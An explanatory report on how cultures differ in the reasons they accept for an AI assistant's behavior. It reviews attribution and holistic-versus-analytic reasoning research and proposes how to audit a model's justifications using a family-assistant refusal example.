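# Cultural differences in what counts as a sensible justification for AI behavior, and how to audit a model for them

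## What a justification of AI behavior is, and what an audit has to find out

A justification of AI behavior is a reason someone offers to show that an AI system acted rightly, or at least acceptably. AI assistants give such reasons all the time. An assistant that turns down a request, for example, usually says why. Psychologists have found that people in different cultures explain other people's behavior differently. Whether cultures also differ in the justifications they accept for a machine's behavior is a newer question. It now matters in practice because developers increasingly train AI models on the reasons for good behavior as well as on examples of it. If one group of people supplied those reasons, the model may have absorbed that group's sense of what needs no further argument. An audit is a structured attempt to find out whether this has happened to a particular model.

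The models in this report are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. These texts may show only a behavior, such as refusing a request, or they may also include a reason why the behavior is right. Rationale-based fine-tuning uses texts that include such reasons, with or without examples of the behavior. A rationale is a written justification attached to a behavior, either in the training data or in the model's output, and it need not be the real cause of the behavior.

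Many of these reasons come from a model spec, or constitution, which is a developer's statement of how its model should behave and, often, why. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). What a grown child owes her parents is also a matter of social norms, so someone has to decide whose norms are relevant.

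Other reasons come from the annotator pool, the people who write, rate or select training examples. Models also write training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built one set of training conversations for its model Claude. Claude drafted the user's question and an answer, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. In a case like that, an auditor would learn little from a list of annotators about where the reasons came from.

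### The reason that moved and the reason that justifies

"Why did it do that?" can be a request for an explanation of what caused the behavior, whether or not the behavior was right, or a request for a justification. Philosophers draw a related line between motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and normative or justifying reasons, which count in favor of an act. The same reason can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which may be both a good reason for it and the minister's own reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but it would not be her reason. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, describes a man who fails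 to notice that a canal is frozen. He has a reason not to jump in, but he cannot act on it because he does not know about it.

Some explanations contain nothing that anyone would offer as a reason. For example, a full causal account of a chatbot's refusal would describe its training and a very long computation, neither of which is a reason to refuse.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) build on this distinction in *Justifiability and AI*. They argue that the common tools for explaining an opaque model, which fit a simpler model to a single decision after the event, are meant to reveal the motivating reason but fail to do so. A justification doesn't have to reveal it. An American appeals judge who reviews a trial judge's ruling asks whether the stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover what really moved the trial judge. People can judge an AI system's justification in the same way,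 without knowing what caused the behavior, and even if someone composed the justification afterwards. This makes it feasible to audit justifications while the models remain opaque, but the audit reveals little about causes. A model whose rationales all appeal to family duty may refuse requests because of something else entirely.

Babic and colleagues call a decision justifiable if a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for it exists. In discussing a patient's place in a queue for kidneys, they appeal to "our moral commitments as a society", so what counts as acceptable may depend on which society is meant. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives a small example of such a difference. Etiquette in some countries calls for a handshake at a first meeting, and in others for a kiss on both cheeks. A reason can therefore be good in one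 place and irrelevant in another without anyone making a mistake. An audit of the kind described here measures which reasons people accept and does not have to decide whether they are right to accept them.

The difference between explaining and justifying behavior also limits what an auditor can conclude from older studies. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviews psychological studies of how people explain behavior, and gives two examples of explanation by outside circumstances: a nurse helps a patient because that is her role, and a man robs a bank because of economic hardship. The nurse's role both explains and justifies her help, but few people would say that hardship justifies the robbery, even though it may explain it. So a finding that a group explains behavior by circumstances can suggest to an auditor which justifications that group will accept,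 but can't establish it.

### One refusal and four reasons for it

Suppose that a family uses an AI assistant to sort and answer its messages. The adult daughter has turned down a job. Her parents share the assistant, and she asks it to make sure that they do not find out. It declines. It does not go and tell them either; it only refuses to hide the news. The assistant could justify this refusal in at least four ways:

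- Honesty: "I won't hide this, because I am committed to being honest."
- Role: "I won't hide this, because I serve the whole family, your parents included."
- Harm: "I won't hide this, because hiding it will probably hurt all of you later."
- Trust: "I won't hide this, because parents and their child should be able to trust each other."

These are behavior-matched justifications, meaning different reasons for exactly the same act. The reader judges which of them is sensible.

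Many readers will find more than one of the four justifications sensible. Philosophers call a reason pro tanto if it favors an act without settling whether to do it. For example, a joke being funny is a reason to tell it, the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, and the right choice depends on which reason is stronger. Two readers can therefore accept all four justifications and still rank them differently. Another reader may think the refusal itself is wrong because an adult's decisions about work are her own business. That reader will probably rate all four justifications low, and an auditor who didn't ask about the refusal separately would mistake an objection to it for an objection to the justifications.

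All four reasons lead to the same answer to this request, but they can lead to different answers in other cases. If the assistant belonged to the daughter alone, the role reason would no longer apply, but the honesty reason still would. The harm reason is a weak objection to hiding plans for a surprise party. Trust between parents and child is irrelevant to a request to keep the news from a recruiter. If training on a reason does affect what a model does, the choice among these four could later change its behavior in situations that nobody thought to test.

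The closest precedent is *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, in which Wen, Han and Williams filmed a robot refusing four improper requests. For each request, they filmed versions in which the robot gave no reason, a reason based on the situation, a reason based on its role, or both. Each of 120 people recruited online watched four of the videos and rated how much they trusted the robot, how well they understood its decisions and how intelligent it seemed. The kind of reason affected the ratings in some scenes. When someone asked the robot to pass an order to its own supervisor, viewers found it more reliable if it mentioned the supervisor than if it mentioned only the workplace. When a student asked for an exam answer, viewers rated the robot more highly if it mentioned the exam than if it mentioned only its role as teacher.

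In one scene, a person asks the robot to keep a friend, Alex, from finding out about a meeting. Viewers were surer that they understood the robot when it gave any reason than when it simply refused, but no reason worked better than another, and trust and perceived intelligence did not change. Wen and colleagues suggest that hiding information seemed so clearly wrong that the refusal needed little support. The family example could have the same problem, although the refusal there is easier to dispute because the daughter's secret is her own. Wen and colleagues also think the workplace reason had little effect because viewers who had not heard that Riley was the supervisor could not make sense of it. Readers of the family example should therefore all have the same facts before they see any reason, or the study will partly measure which reason gave them more new information. The experiment did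 not compare cultures.

### Culture, country and common sense

Culture here means the attitudes, values, beliefs and behaviors that a group shares and passes down through generations, a definition that Peters and Carman take from the psychologist David Matsumoto. Common sense is narrower, covering only what members of a group accept without argument and expect other members to accept. An audit needs a separate question about that expectation, because a reader in a group that prizes family roles might privately prefer the honesty reason and still predict, correctly, that her neighbors would find it strange.

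Studies mostly sort people by country because it is easy to record and recruit by, but country is only a rough stand-in for culture. Peters and Carman point out that people within one country usually differ too much for its borders to define a culture, though they too use country or region to classify the samples in other people's studies. The family in the example might live in Toronto, with parents who grew up in Punjab and a daughter who did not. A country average would describe neither generation well, and their disagreement about the refusal might be larger than the difference between two countries' averages. An auditor who samples by country can still learn something if she also records details such as language, region, age and migration, and reports how much people within each country disagree.

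### The claim in four steps

The worry that prompts an audit sounds like a single claim, that a model has one group's common sense built into it. It is really a chain of four, and each could be false:

1. People in different cultures prefer different reasons for the same AI behavior.
2. Training on reasons changes a model.
3. The reasons in the training data come from a narrow group.
4. The model therefore favors that group's reasons.

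Testing whether people in different cultures prefer different reasons requires ratings from more than one culture of justifications for the same behavior. The test compares preferences between reasons rather than overall scores. Suppose readers in one country rate the honesty reason 6 and the role reason 5 on a seven-point scale, while readers in another rate them 5 and 4. The second country's lower scores may only reflect response style, a group's habit in using a scale. Both countries prefer the honesty reason by one point, so the difference between their preferences is (6 − 5) − (5 − 4) = 0. If readers in the second country had instead given 4 and 5, the difference would be (6 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 2. A claim that cultures prefer different reasons needs evidence of this kind of difference, called a culture-by-reason interaction. In 2024, Peters and Carman knew of no study that had tested whether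 culture affects how people respond to AI outputs that cite a system's inner states compared with outputs that cite its task or rules.

Measuring the effect of training requires an experiment on models. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with good reasoning improved Claude's behavior more than examples of the right behavior alone. But they compared richer reasoning with thinner reasoning, and an audit of cultural bias has to test what happens when one acceptable reason replaces another. The direct test is to train two copies of the same model on the same refusals, one with honesty reasons and the other with role reasons, and compare them on requests that were not in the training data.

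The evidence for where a model's reasons came from is mostly records of who wrote the spec, where the annotators lived, what instructions they followed, and which model drafted the rationales. The developer holds many of these records, and an outside auditor may have to work from whatever the developer publishes. A varied list of annot nationalities is not enough evidence, because annotators in thirty countries who all follow the same instructions may well write reasons that reflect only one country's views.

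To show that a model favors a group's reasons, an auditor has to test the model itself. She records, in several languages, which justifications it offers unprompted and how it rates those she supplies, then compares the results with the human ratings. She needs further evidence to show that the fine-tuning in question caused the preference. The model might favor the honesty reason because of text it learned from before any fine-tuning, or because the auditor asked in English. Comparing the model before and after that fine-tuning helps to separate these causes.

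Doubts about the steps compound. Someone who gives each of four steps an 80 percent chance, if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Establishing part of the chain can still be worthwhile. For example, a family that keeps getting reasons it finds odd has the same complaint whatever the cause, which matters mainly to whoever has to fix the problem.

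The auditor first chooses which cultural differences to test, since no study can cover them all, and reviews what researchers know about how people judge a machine's reasons and what training on reasons does. Then she traces whose reasons went into the model. She runs the rating study with people before testing the model, because she needs human ratings to compare with the model's preferences. After both, someone has to decide what to do about any difference, and leaving the model as it is can be a reasonable decision.

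## Choosing what to test: causes in the person or in the situation

Psychologists call a judgment about what caused someone's behavior an attribution. In a dispositional attribution, the cause is the person's traits, beliefs or wishes, and in a situational attribution, it is roles, rules or circumstances. If a driver runs a red light, one onlooker may think he is reckless while another supposes he is taking someone to hospital. This contrast is a good place for an auditor to start looking for cultural differences, because researchers have compared cultures on it since the 1980s and AI assistants can give reasons of both kinds. In the family example, the honesty reason refers to what the assistant is like, and the role reason refers to the position it holds.

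Summaries of this research often confuse two claims about culture. One is that people in different cultures explain behavior differently. The other is that they differ in correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a trait or attitude from behavior even when the situation largely dictated it. For example, if a teacher tells a student to write an essay in favor of the death penalty, readers who know about the instruction still tend to conclude that the student supports the death penalty. Many psychologists call this mistake the fundamental attribution error. People in two countries could make it equally often and still give quite different explanations for a murder they read about in the newspaper.

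### Explaining crimes and fish

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller published a comparison of how Americans and Hindus in India explain other people's behavior. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook figure based on her data, gives the share of explanations that referred to the person, among those that referred to either the person or the situation. The share was higher among the Americans, and the gap was wider between adults than between children. This suggests that people acquire the habit as they grow up in a culture. But this share rises whether people mention traits more or circumstances less, so we can't tell from it whether the Indian adults thought less about traits or more about circumstances.

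Ten years later Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, compared American and Chinese explanations in three studies. In one, students watched animations of a blue fish near a group of fish. Sometimes the blue fish joined the group, and sometimes it swam away or the group caught up with it. American students tended to explain its movements by something inside the fish, and Chinese students by something outside it. Their explanations did not differ when the animations showed a circle and a rectangle, so the difference seems specific to social behavior. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, cite a 2024 replication of the fish study by Cao and colleagues that found a similar difference.

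The other two studies concerned two murder cases in the United States. A Chinese physics student had shot his adviser, and an American postal worker had shot his supervisor. Morris and Peng found that English-language newspapers said more about the killers' characters, while Chinese-language newspapers said more about their circumstances. They then asked American and Chinese graduate students to rate the importance of 9 dispositional and 19 situational causes. The American students rated the dispositional causes higher than the Chinese students did, and the situational causes lower.

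*Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a chapter from the US National Academies, treats results like these from India, China and Japan as anomalies. These findings led some theorists to question whether the independent person is the natural unit for psychology to study.

### A failed repetition in Taiwan

The murder study is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. 連, 朱 and colleagues (2006) pointed out two problems with it in *華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* ("Do Chinese people lack the fundamental and ultimate attribution errors?"), a paper from National Taiwan University. The Chinese participants were students living in the United States, and newcomers may notice circumstances more because circumstances constrain them more. The two stories also differed in more than the killer's nationality. The student had missed a nomination for an academic prize, while the postal worker had lost his job at an office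 where other staff also resented the management.

To separate these influences, the Taiwanese researchers wrote two versions of each story, one with a Taiwanese killer and one with an American. They gave one of the four versions to each of 88 students in Taiwan, who rated 28 causes from 1 to 7. The students gave more weight to traits than to circumstances overall, the opposite of what the original conclusion predicts. Most of that difference came from the story about the killer who was a student, where traits averaged about 4.6 and circumstances 3.8. In the story about the postal worker, traits averaged 3.6 and circumstances 3.8. Changing the story moved the trait ratings by almost a full point within the same population. The study had no American group, so it cannot show that the two cultures are alike. But an auditor who wrote only one scenario could easily mistake an effect of the plot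 for an effect of culture.

連 and colleagues also offer an explanation that complicates the contrast. Some circumstances, such as unfair treatment, push a person toward an act, and others, such as a strong norm against harming one's teacher, hold him back. Someone who notices the norm may judge the killer's character more harshly because he violated it. Paying close attention to the situation can therefore increase dispositional attribution. In the family example, a reader who feels strongly that children should not keep secrets from their parents may see the assistant's refusal as merely normal, while a reader with the opposite norm may see it as a sign of what kind of assistant it is.

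Readers' loyalties matter too. In a second study, the same researchers asked students at one university to rate, from 0 to 100, 25 possible causes of a candidate's defeat in Taiwan's 2000 presidential election. The candidate's supporters rated his personal qualities at 57.5 and the circumstances at 50.1, while non-supporters rated them at 69.1 and 39.7. Readers who side with the daughter may differ in the same way from those who side with her parents, so an auditor should ask readers whose side they are on.

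### Inferring attitudes from assigned essays

The claim about correspondence bias needs its own evidence, because the murder and fish studies did not ask people to allow for a known constraint on behavior. Krull and colleagues tested it in 1999 with students from the United States, Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to 連 and colleagues, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they inferred people's attitudes and abilities from their behavior. How individualist or collectivist a student's own values were did not matter either. If East Asians lacked the bias, this study should have found a large difference.

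Miyamoto and Kitayama did find a difference between the countries in 2002. They gave 58 American and 49 Japanese students an essay for or against the death penalty, told them that the writer had been assigned the position, and asked what the writer really thought, on a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favor). The Americans gave average ratings of 10.8 for writers of essays in favor and 3.3 for writers of essays against, a gap of 7.5 points. The Japanese gave ratings of 9.3 and 7.0, a gap of 2.3. However, both groups inferred a matching attitude when the essay was long and persuasive. The Japanese were more hesitant than the Americans to do so only when it was short and weak.

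*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) included this task when it repeated 28 published findings with samples from 36 countries and territories. The bias itself replicated. Among 7,197 participants, the average guesses were 11.0 for writers who had argued in favor and 4.5 for writers who had argued against, a very large difference of 1.82 standard deviations. Because this figure pools participants from all countries, it shows that people in general infer attitudes from assigned essays, but not whether Americans do so more than Japanese.

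Klein and colleagues also examined variation between samples and, over all 28 findings, saw little difference between Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies and others. That overall result doesn't settle whether the essay effect differs between cultures. Most of the findings that did vary significantly between samples were among those with the largest effects, and the essay effect was one of the largest. The comparison was also between two very broad groups of countries, whereas the original claim was about Japan and the United States. The bias is common and strong, but the cultural difference in it is much less certain.

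Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) had already proposed a reading that fits most of this. In their review, *Causal attribution across cultures*, they concluded that people think in terms of dispositions in cultures worldwide. In their view, East Asians differ mainly in believing more strongly that context matters to behavior, and avoid correspondence bias more than Westerners do as long as the constraint on the person is salient.

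In two experiments, Koreans gave more weight than Americans to a circumstance that was in plain view. In the first, participants learned that an essay writer had been assigned a position, and both groups still inferred that the writer agreed with it. When participants first had to write such an essay themselves, using the same arguments, Koreans made this inference less strongly than Americans did. In the second, participants predicted how many people would lend someone the bus fare. Koreans predicted more lending than Americans did when the potential lenders had plenty of change, and less when they had only enough for themselves.

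Choi and colleagues add that East Asians tend to see dispositions as more changeable. Some readers might therefore reject a reason such as "I am honest by nature" because it implies a fixed nature, even though they accept reasons about character.

### Can pictures switch the habit on?

Differences between two countries are hard to attribute to culture because countries also differ in wealth, schooling, politics and much else. Some researchers have tried to get around this problem with cultural priming. They take people who know two cultures well, show them symbols of one, and check whether they then think in the style of that culture. If this worked reliably, an auditor could randomly assign people in a single city to be primed with one culture or the other, and would have much less recruiting to do.

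In the founding study, Hong and colleagues (1997) showed students in Hong Kong pictures of either Chinese icons, such as the Great Wall, or American ones, such as Mickey Mouse. The students then saw a fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, how confident they were that it was leading the others (an internal cause) rather than being chased by them. Students who had seen American pictures averaged 7.2, and those who had seen Chinese pictures averaged 6.3.

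Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*, tried to reproduce this in six experiments with 2,671 people, preregistering the design and analysis of each. In the first, the averages were 8.8 after American pictures and 8.7 after Chinese ones, a difference well within chance. Later experiments used better pictures, recruited adults as well as students, made the contrast between individual and group more obvious, and presented the materials only in English and then only in Chinese. None of them found the effect, and neither did an analysis that combined them.

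In the same year, Wang and colleagues reported that priming did work. Among 107 students in Hong Kong, those who saw American pictures scored 3.24 for internal causes on a five-point scale, against 2.70 for those who saw Chinese pictures. Among 272 students in mainland China, the scores were 3.33 and 2.96. Among 258 mainland adults born before China began opening its economy in 1978, they were 3.00 and 2.89, not a significant difference. Wang and colleagues think the students have absorbed some American culture and the older adults have not, though they accept that age itself could be the reason.

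The six null results deserve more weight. They come from many more people and from analyses fixed in advance, while Wang and colleagues did not preregister their studies. Wang and colleagues' Hong Kong effect is also surprisingly large, at about 1.5 standard deviations. The original figures work out to about 0.4, and psychological effects more often shrink than grow when replicated. Still, the two teams used different fish, pictures and rating questions, and Wang and colleagues averaged ten ratings while Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales's first experiment used one. Averaging reduces random error, which could explain part of the gap.

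Chinese and American explanations could still differ even if priming fails, because the pictures may be too weak a nudge or Hong Kong may have changed since 1997. But an auditor can't use priming as a shortcut. She has to recruit people who live in the cultures she wants to compare, and she should not rely on students alone. In Wang and colleagues' research, the mainland students averaged 3.20 for internal causes after neutral pictures, and the older adults averaged 2.93. These were separate samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a study of students could understate how far a country differs from the United States.

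### A preferred explanation may carry little weight

All of the evidence so far is about explanations, not justifications. *Not That Important Why You Did It* (Park, Vepachedu and colleagues, 2025) complicates the natural assumption that people who explain behavior by circumstances are also readier to excuse it on those grounds.

Park and colleagues asked 91 European Americans and 76 East Asian Americans how much blame people deserved for various misdeeds, such as stealing a cousin's credit card. The participants then judged whether each misdeed came mainly from the person or from the situation. Both groups assigned more blame when they saw the cause in the person, but this link was stronger among European Americans (coefficient 0.38) than among East Asian Americans (0.23). East Asian Americans also assigned slightly more blame overall. The researchers found the same pattern for punishment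 in two further studies. They conclude that cultures differ in how much the cause of an act matters to people, as well as in which causes they see.

All the participants in these comparisons were recruited in the United States or through American panels, and they were judging crimes, so the finding may not carry over to an assistant that declines to hide a message. But it is enough to rule out the simple prediction that people who explain an action by someone's role will also consider that role an important reason for it. Readers in Seoul might well explain the assistant's refusal by its role in the family and still consider that role a rather unimportant reason for refusing.

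### Turning the contrast into test items

An auditor can build test items on the claim that East Asian readers, on average, give more weight than North American readers to a circumstance that is plainly in view, though this claim is still a hypothesis when applied to justifications. The stronger claim, that East Asians do not think in terms of character, is not worth testing because the evidence already contradicts it. This literature offers much less evidence about most other parts of the world, so an audit there would be exploratory.

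The honesty and role reasons from the family example are a poor pair for this purpose. They differ in where they place the reason, but also in the value they appeal to, so a reader who chose the role reason might simply care more about family duty than about honesty. A better pair keeps the value constant:

- Person: "I won't hide this, because I care about being honest with everyone who uses this account."
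- Situation: "I won't hide this, because sharing an account means being honest with everyone who uses it."

Each has 16 words, appeals to honesty and mentions the shared account. In the first, the demand for honesty comes from the assistant, and in the second it comes from the arrangement. "I care about" also avoids suggesting a fixed nature. A second pair could appeal to the family as a whole, with 13 words each:

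- Person: "I won't hide this, because I am loyal to everyone in this family."
- Situation: "I won't hide this, because my job includes serving everyone in this family."

The auditor needs several pairs, preferably spread over several scenarios, given how much the choice of story mattered in Taiwan. Reasons about groups should be a separate category. Morris and his co-authors argue in a later review that American culture mainly treats agency, the power to act, as belonging to individuals, while other cultures place it mainly in groups or in non-human actors such as deities or fate. "This family does not keep secrets" describes the family as having its own character, so filing it under "situation" would obscure the difference the auditor wants to measure.

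Cultures may disagree on whether a sentence is about the person or the situation. 連 and colleagues asked half of their participants to sort the 28 causes of the murders. More than 70 percent classed a desire for revenge, unstable emotions from loneliness and a temporary loss of reason through anger as personal, although the original researchers had counted all three as situational. Before the main study, the auditor should ask a few dozen people in each country to sort her sentences into "about the assistant", "about the situation" and "both", and drop any that the countries sort differently.

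The same people can check that the two sentences in a pair are equally clear, natural and informative. They should not be asked to help make the sentences equally *convincing* in each country, because how convincing readers find a reason is what the study measures. An auditor who rewrote the sentences until every country found both reasons equally good would remove the difference she was looking for.

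In the main study, readers should rate each reason on its own scale. A single scale running from "person" to "situation" forces them to lower one rating to raise the other, but the Taiwanese students often rated one kind of cause highly without rating the other lower. The auditor then checks for a culture-by-reason interaction, meaning that the gap between the ratings of the two reasons differs by culture. The hypothesis can be right even if readers in both Japan and the United States prefer the situation reason, as long as the Japanese readers prefer it by a wider margin.

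She can also test the claim about circumstances in plain view. Every reader learns that the parents share the assistant, but half the readers answer a question about who uses it just before they read the refusal. If Choi and colleagues are right, the gap between countries should be larger among those readers. If the gap is the same in both halves, some other difference between the countries is probably responsible, such as a general dislike of software that talks about caring.

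The auditor should check that dislike separately, because a reader may reject "I care about being honest" only because they think a program cannot care. The auditor can give another set of readers the same story with the assistant replaced by a human secretary who refuses in the same words. If the countries differ about the assistant but agree about the secretary, the difference comes from what people think an AI is, not from whether they prefer reasons about persons or about situations.

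## Choosing what to test: analytic and holistic reasoning

The claim that East Asians give more weight to circumstances is part of a broader theory. In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) argue that people in East Asia tend to reason holistically and people in the West analytically. Holistic reasoners start from the whole scene, explain events by how things relate to each other, and regard change and contradiction as normal. Analytic reasoners separate an object from its surroundings, categorize it and apply the rules for that category. They also rely more on formal logic and try to avoid contradiction.

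An assistant that says "I never hide messages from people who share an account" is applying a rule to a category of cases. If the theory extends to justifications, Americans should on average find this reason more sensible than Koreans do. But only a few of the experiments behind the theory asked people to judge or give reasons, and attempts to repeat experiments of this kind have had mixed results. An auditor therefore has to consider each part of the theory separately.

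### Farmers, traders and debaters

Nisbett and colleagues trace the two styles to ancient China and Greece. Chinese farmers, especially rice farmers, had to cooperate with their neighbors, and they lived under a large, hierarchical state. They therefore needed to pay attention to the people around them, and this habit may have extended to their surroundings in general. Greece is mountainous and suited herding, fishing and trade better than large-scale farming. Greeks were freer to focus on an object and their own plans for it. They could also argue in public at little risk, and dissidents could leave by sea.

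In this account, logic and compromise both began as ways of handling disagreement. People who debated freely developed rules for it, including the rule that no statement can be both true and false. Where people had to preserve harmony, they learned to look for a middle way in which both sides were partly right.

Nisbett and colleagues call this origin story speculative. They also acknowledge that medieval Europe resembled ancient China in many ways, so the Greek style did not persist continuously. An auditor doesn't need the story, because it doesn't affect how she would measure people's preferences today. But one part of the theory affects whom she recruits. If social life sustains a style of reasoning, people who move to another society should change, and there is some evidence that they do. In several of the experiments, Asian Americans scored between East Asians and European Americans,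 and in one, where participants learned to sort cartoon animals by a rule, they did almost exactly as well as European Americans. In the Toronto family, the daughter's ancestry would therefore be a poor guide to her ratings.

### Fish, cows, penguins and prisoners

To study attention, Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American participants animated underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. Americans usually began by describing the main fish, while Japanese participants usually began with the background. The two groups mentioned details of the fish equally often, but the Japanese participants made about 70 percent more statements about the background.

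The usual test of categorization is the triad task, in which people decide which two of three things belong together. People who sort by category pair a cow with a chicken, since both are animals, while people who sort by relationship pair it with grass, since cows eat grass. In 1972 Chiu gave American and Chinese children pictures such as a man, a woman and a child. The Chinese children tended to pair the woman with the child because the mother takes care of the baby, while the American children tended to pair the man with the woman because both are adults. Ji and Nisbett later found the same contrast among college students. Chinese students who spoke English relied more on relationships when they did the task in Chinese than in English, but in later research, people from Hong Kong and Singapore gave equally relational answers in both languages.

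Norenzayan and colleagues tested logical reasoning with arguments such as "All birds have ulnar arteries, therefore all eagles have ulnar arteries." The argument is just as valid with penguins in place of eagles. European Americans found both versions equally convincing, while Koreans were more convinced by typical examples like the eagle. In another experiment, Korean students were more likely than American students to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was implausible. The two groups did equally well on abstract arguments with no content, so the difference was in how they responded when logic and experience disagreed, not in their ability to use logic.

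Peng and Nisbett gave some participants two research findings that seemed to conflict, and gave others only one of the two. For example, one finding implied that prisons should keep older inmates because they had committed violent crimes, and the other that prisons should release them first because they were unlikely to reoffend. Chinese participants who read both findings rated them equally plausible. Americans who read both rated the more plausible one higher than Americans who read only that one did. Both responses are hard to defend, since learning of contrary evidence should not make anyone more confident.

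Two more experiments come closer to what an audit measures. In the first, Peng and Nisbett gave Chinese and American graduate students in the natural sciences two arguments for the same conclusion and asked which they preferred. One argument for the existence of God was that a chain of causes must begin somewhere. The other was that two people looking at a cup each see only part of it, so someone must stand above all perspectives and see the whole truth. Americans preferred the first argument, and Chinese participants preferred the second. This resembles a test of behavior-matched justifications, because only the reasons differ. But the experiment covered only two conclusions. The arguments about God also differ in subject as well as logical form, so an interest in causes or in perspectives could also explain the preferences.

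In the second, Briley, Morris and Simonson had people choose among three products. Two were each best on a different feature, and the third was in between on both. When they only had to choose, Americans and East Asians picked the compromise about equally often. When they also had to give reasons, the Americans moved toward an extreme product and the East Asians toward the compromise. Americans more often justified their choice with a rule, such as that memory matters more than disk space, while Chinese participants more often said that both matter. This is the most relevant result in the review because the cultural difference appeared only when people had to justify themselves, although someone choosing a computer has much less at stake than a family with a secret.

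### Mixed results from replications

Cao, Carstensen and colleagues (2024), in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, repeated a broad set of these experiments with adults in both countries. Five tasks showed robust differences in the predicted direction, five showed none, and two showed small differences in the opposite direction. If the countries did not differ, we would expect fewer than one of the twelve tasks to show a significant difference by chance, so the five are good evidence that some differences exist. But how well known a task is was a poor predictor of whether it would show the expected difference.

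The tasks that worked included describing pictures from memory and explaining a crime. The crime task follows Morris and Peng's murder study, so it supports that study but not the fish animations, for which Wang and colleagues cite it. In one task that failed, participants chose one of five stickers, four of them the same color, which was meant to reveal a preference for uniqueness. The data and code are public, so an auditor can look up how a particular task, such as the triads, performed before borrowing it. An earlier attempt with university students, *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication*, reproduced few of the expected differences.

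In *Cognitive diversity in context*, Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave four tasks to children aged 3 to 12 (108 in the United States and 117 in China after exclusions). As predicted, the Chinese children gave more situational explanations. The two groups did not differ in whether they thought a pair of blocks started a machine because of the individual blocks or because of the relation between them. In the sticker task, the Chinese children chose the unique color more often than the U.S. children (76 percent against 61 percent), the opposite of the original finding.

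The children also described pictures. American children began with the main object in 86 percent of their descriptions, and Chinese children in 81 percent. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but small. If each country contributed the same number of descriptions, one that began with the main object would have about a 51 percent chance of coming from an American child. An auditor should expect some differences between justifications to be this small, and recruit enough people to detect them.

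The theory has predicted results less well outside the comparison of East Asia with the United States. In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) tested 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. The students did three perceptual tasks, some involving hierarchical figures, such as a large letter made up of small ones, and others involving a simple shape hidden in a complex one. The researchers used reaction times to estimate how analytically or holistically the students processed the figures. The countries differed, but not as the theory predicts.

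This doesn't refute the East Asian findings, because Taiwan was the only East Asian sample and none of the tasks involved arguments or contradictions. But an auditor can't assume that Ghanaians or Brazilians will share a preference found in Japan just because all three countries count as "holistic". Western countries also differ from one another. Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009) found that North Americans focused on single objects more than British and German participants did, so an auditor comparing Seoul with Berlin should not expect the differences that researchers found between Seoul and Michigan.

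### Groups can differ without types of people

A short test of cognitive style probably won't explain an individual reader's ratings. In a 2010 study, Na and colleagues used ten measures of analytic and holistic thinking and ten of social orientation, meaning how much people see themselves as independent or as connected to others. The measures distinguished between groups, but the correlations among them were negligible. For instance, a person who grouped things by relationship was hardly more likely than anyone else to give other holistic answers. As Carstensen and colleagues point out, this complicates any explanation that links how a society is organized to how its individual members think.

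Two countries can differ clearly across a set of tasks even if people's scores on those tasks are uncorrelated within each country. If the countries differ by half a standard deviation on each of ten such tasks, their total scores differ by about 1.6 standard deviations (10 × 0.5 ÷ √10), which separates them quite well. Yet within either country, someone who scores high on one task is no more likely than her neighbors to score high on another, so "holistic" describes a pattern in the country's averages rather than a kind of person.

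An auditor therefore can't label a reader holistic for pairing the cow with the grass, or use that answer to predict which reason for the refusal the reader will prefer. The auditor also can't use a model's answers to triads to infer which justifications it tends to favor. To measure preferences between reasons, the auditor has to ask about them directly, with several items for each contrast. The auditor should also check whether the items for each contrast correlate within each country before averaging them.

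### Standards for arguments that people share

Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, reviews the experiments on logic and contradiction and finds no qualitative difference in how Easterners and Westerners deal with arguments. He thinks both can reason analytically or holistically in the right context. He therefore disputes the impression, which the theory of analytic and holistic reasoning can give, that East Asians have little use for argument. Mercier has a stake in the matter because he defends a theory that people evolved the ability to reason to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. That theory would be seriously undermined if whole cultures lacked argumentation.

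In *Japanese preschoolers’ evaluation of circular and non-circular arguments*, Mercier, Sudo and colleagues (2017) tested whether five-year-olds in Tokyo prefer non-circular arguments to circular ones. The children helped a boy find his dog after two girls pointed in different directions. One girl said the dog had gone her way because she had seen it go there, and the other said it had gone her way because it had gone that way. In the first experiment, the children followed the girl who had seen the dog 62 percent of the time, which was not quite distinguishable from chance. In a revised version, 32 of 41 children (78 percent) followed her. Swiss children and Maya children in Guatemala had shown the same preference in earlier experiments.

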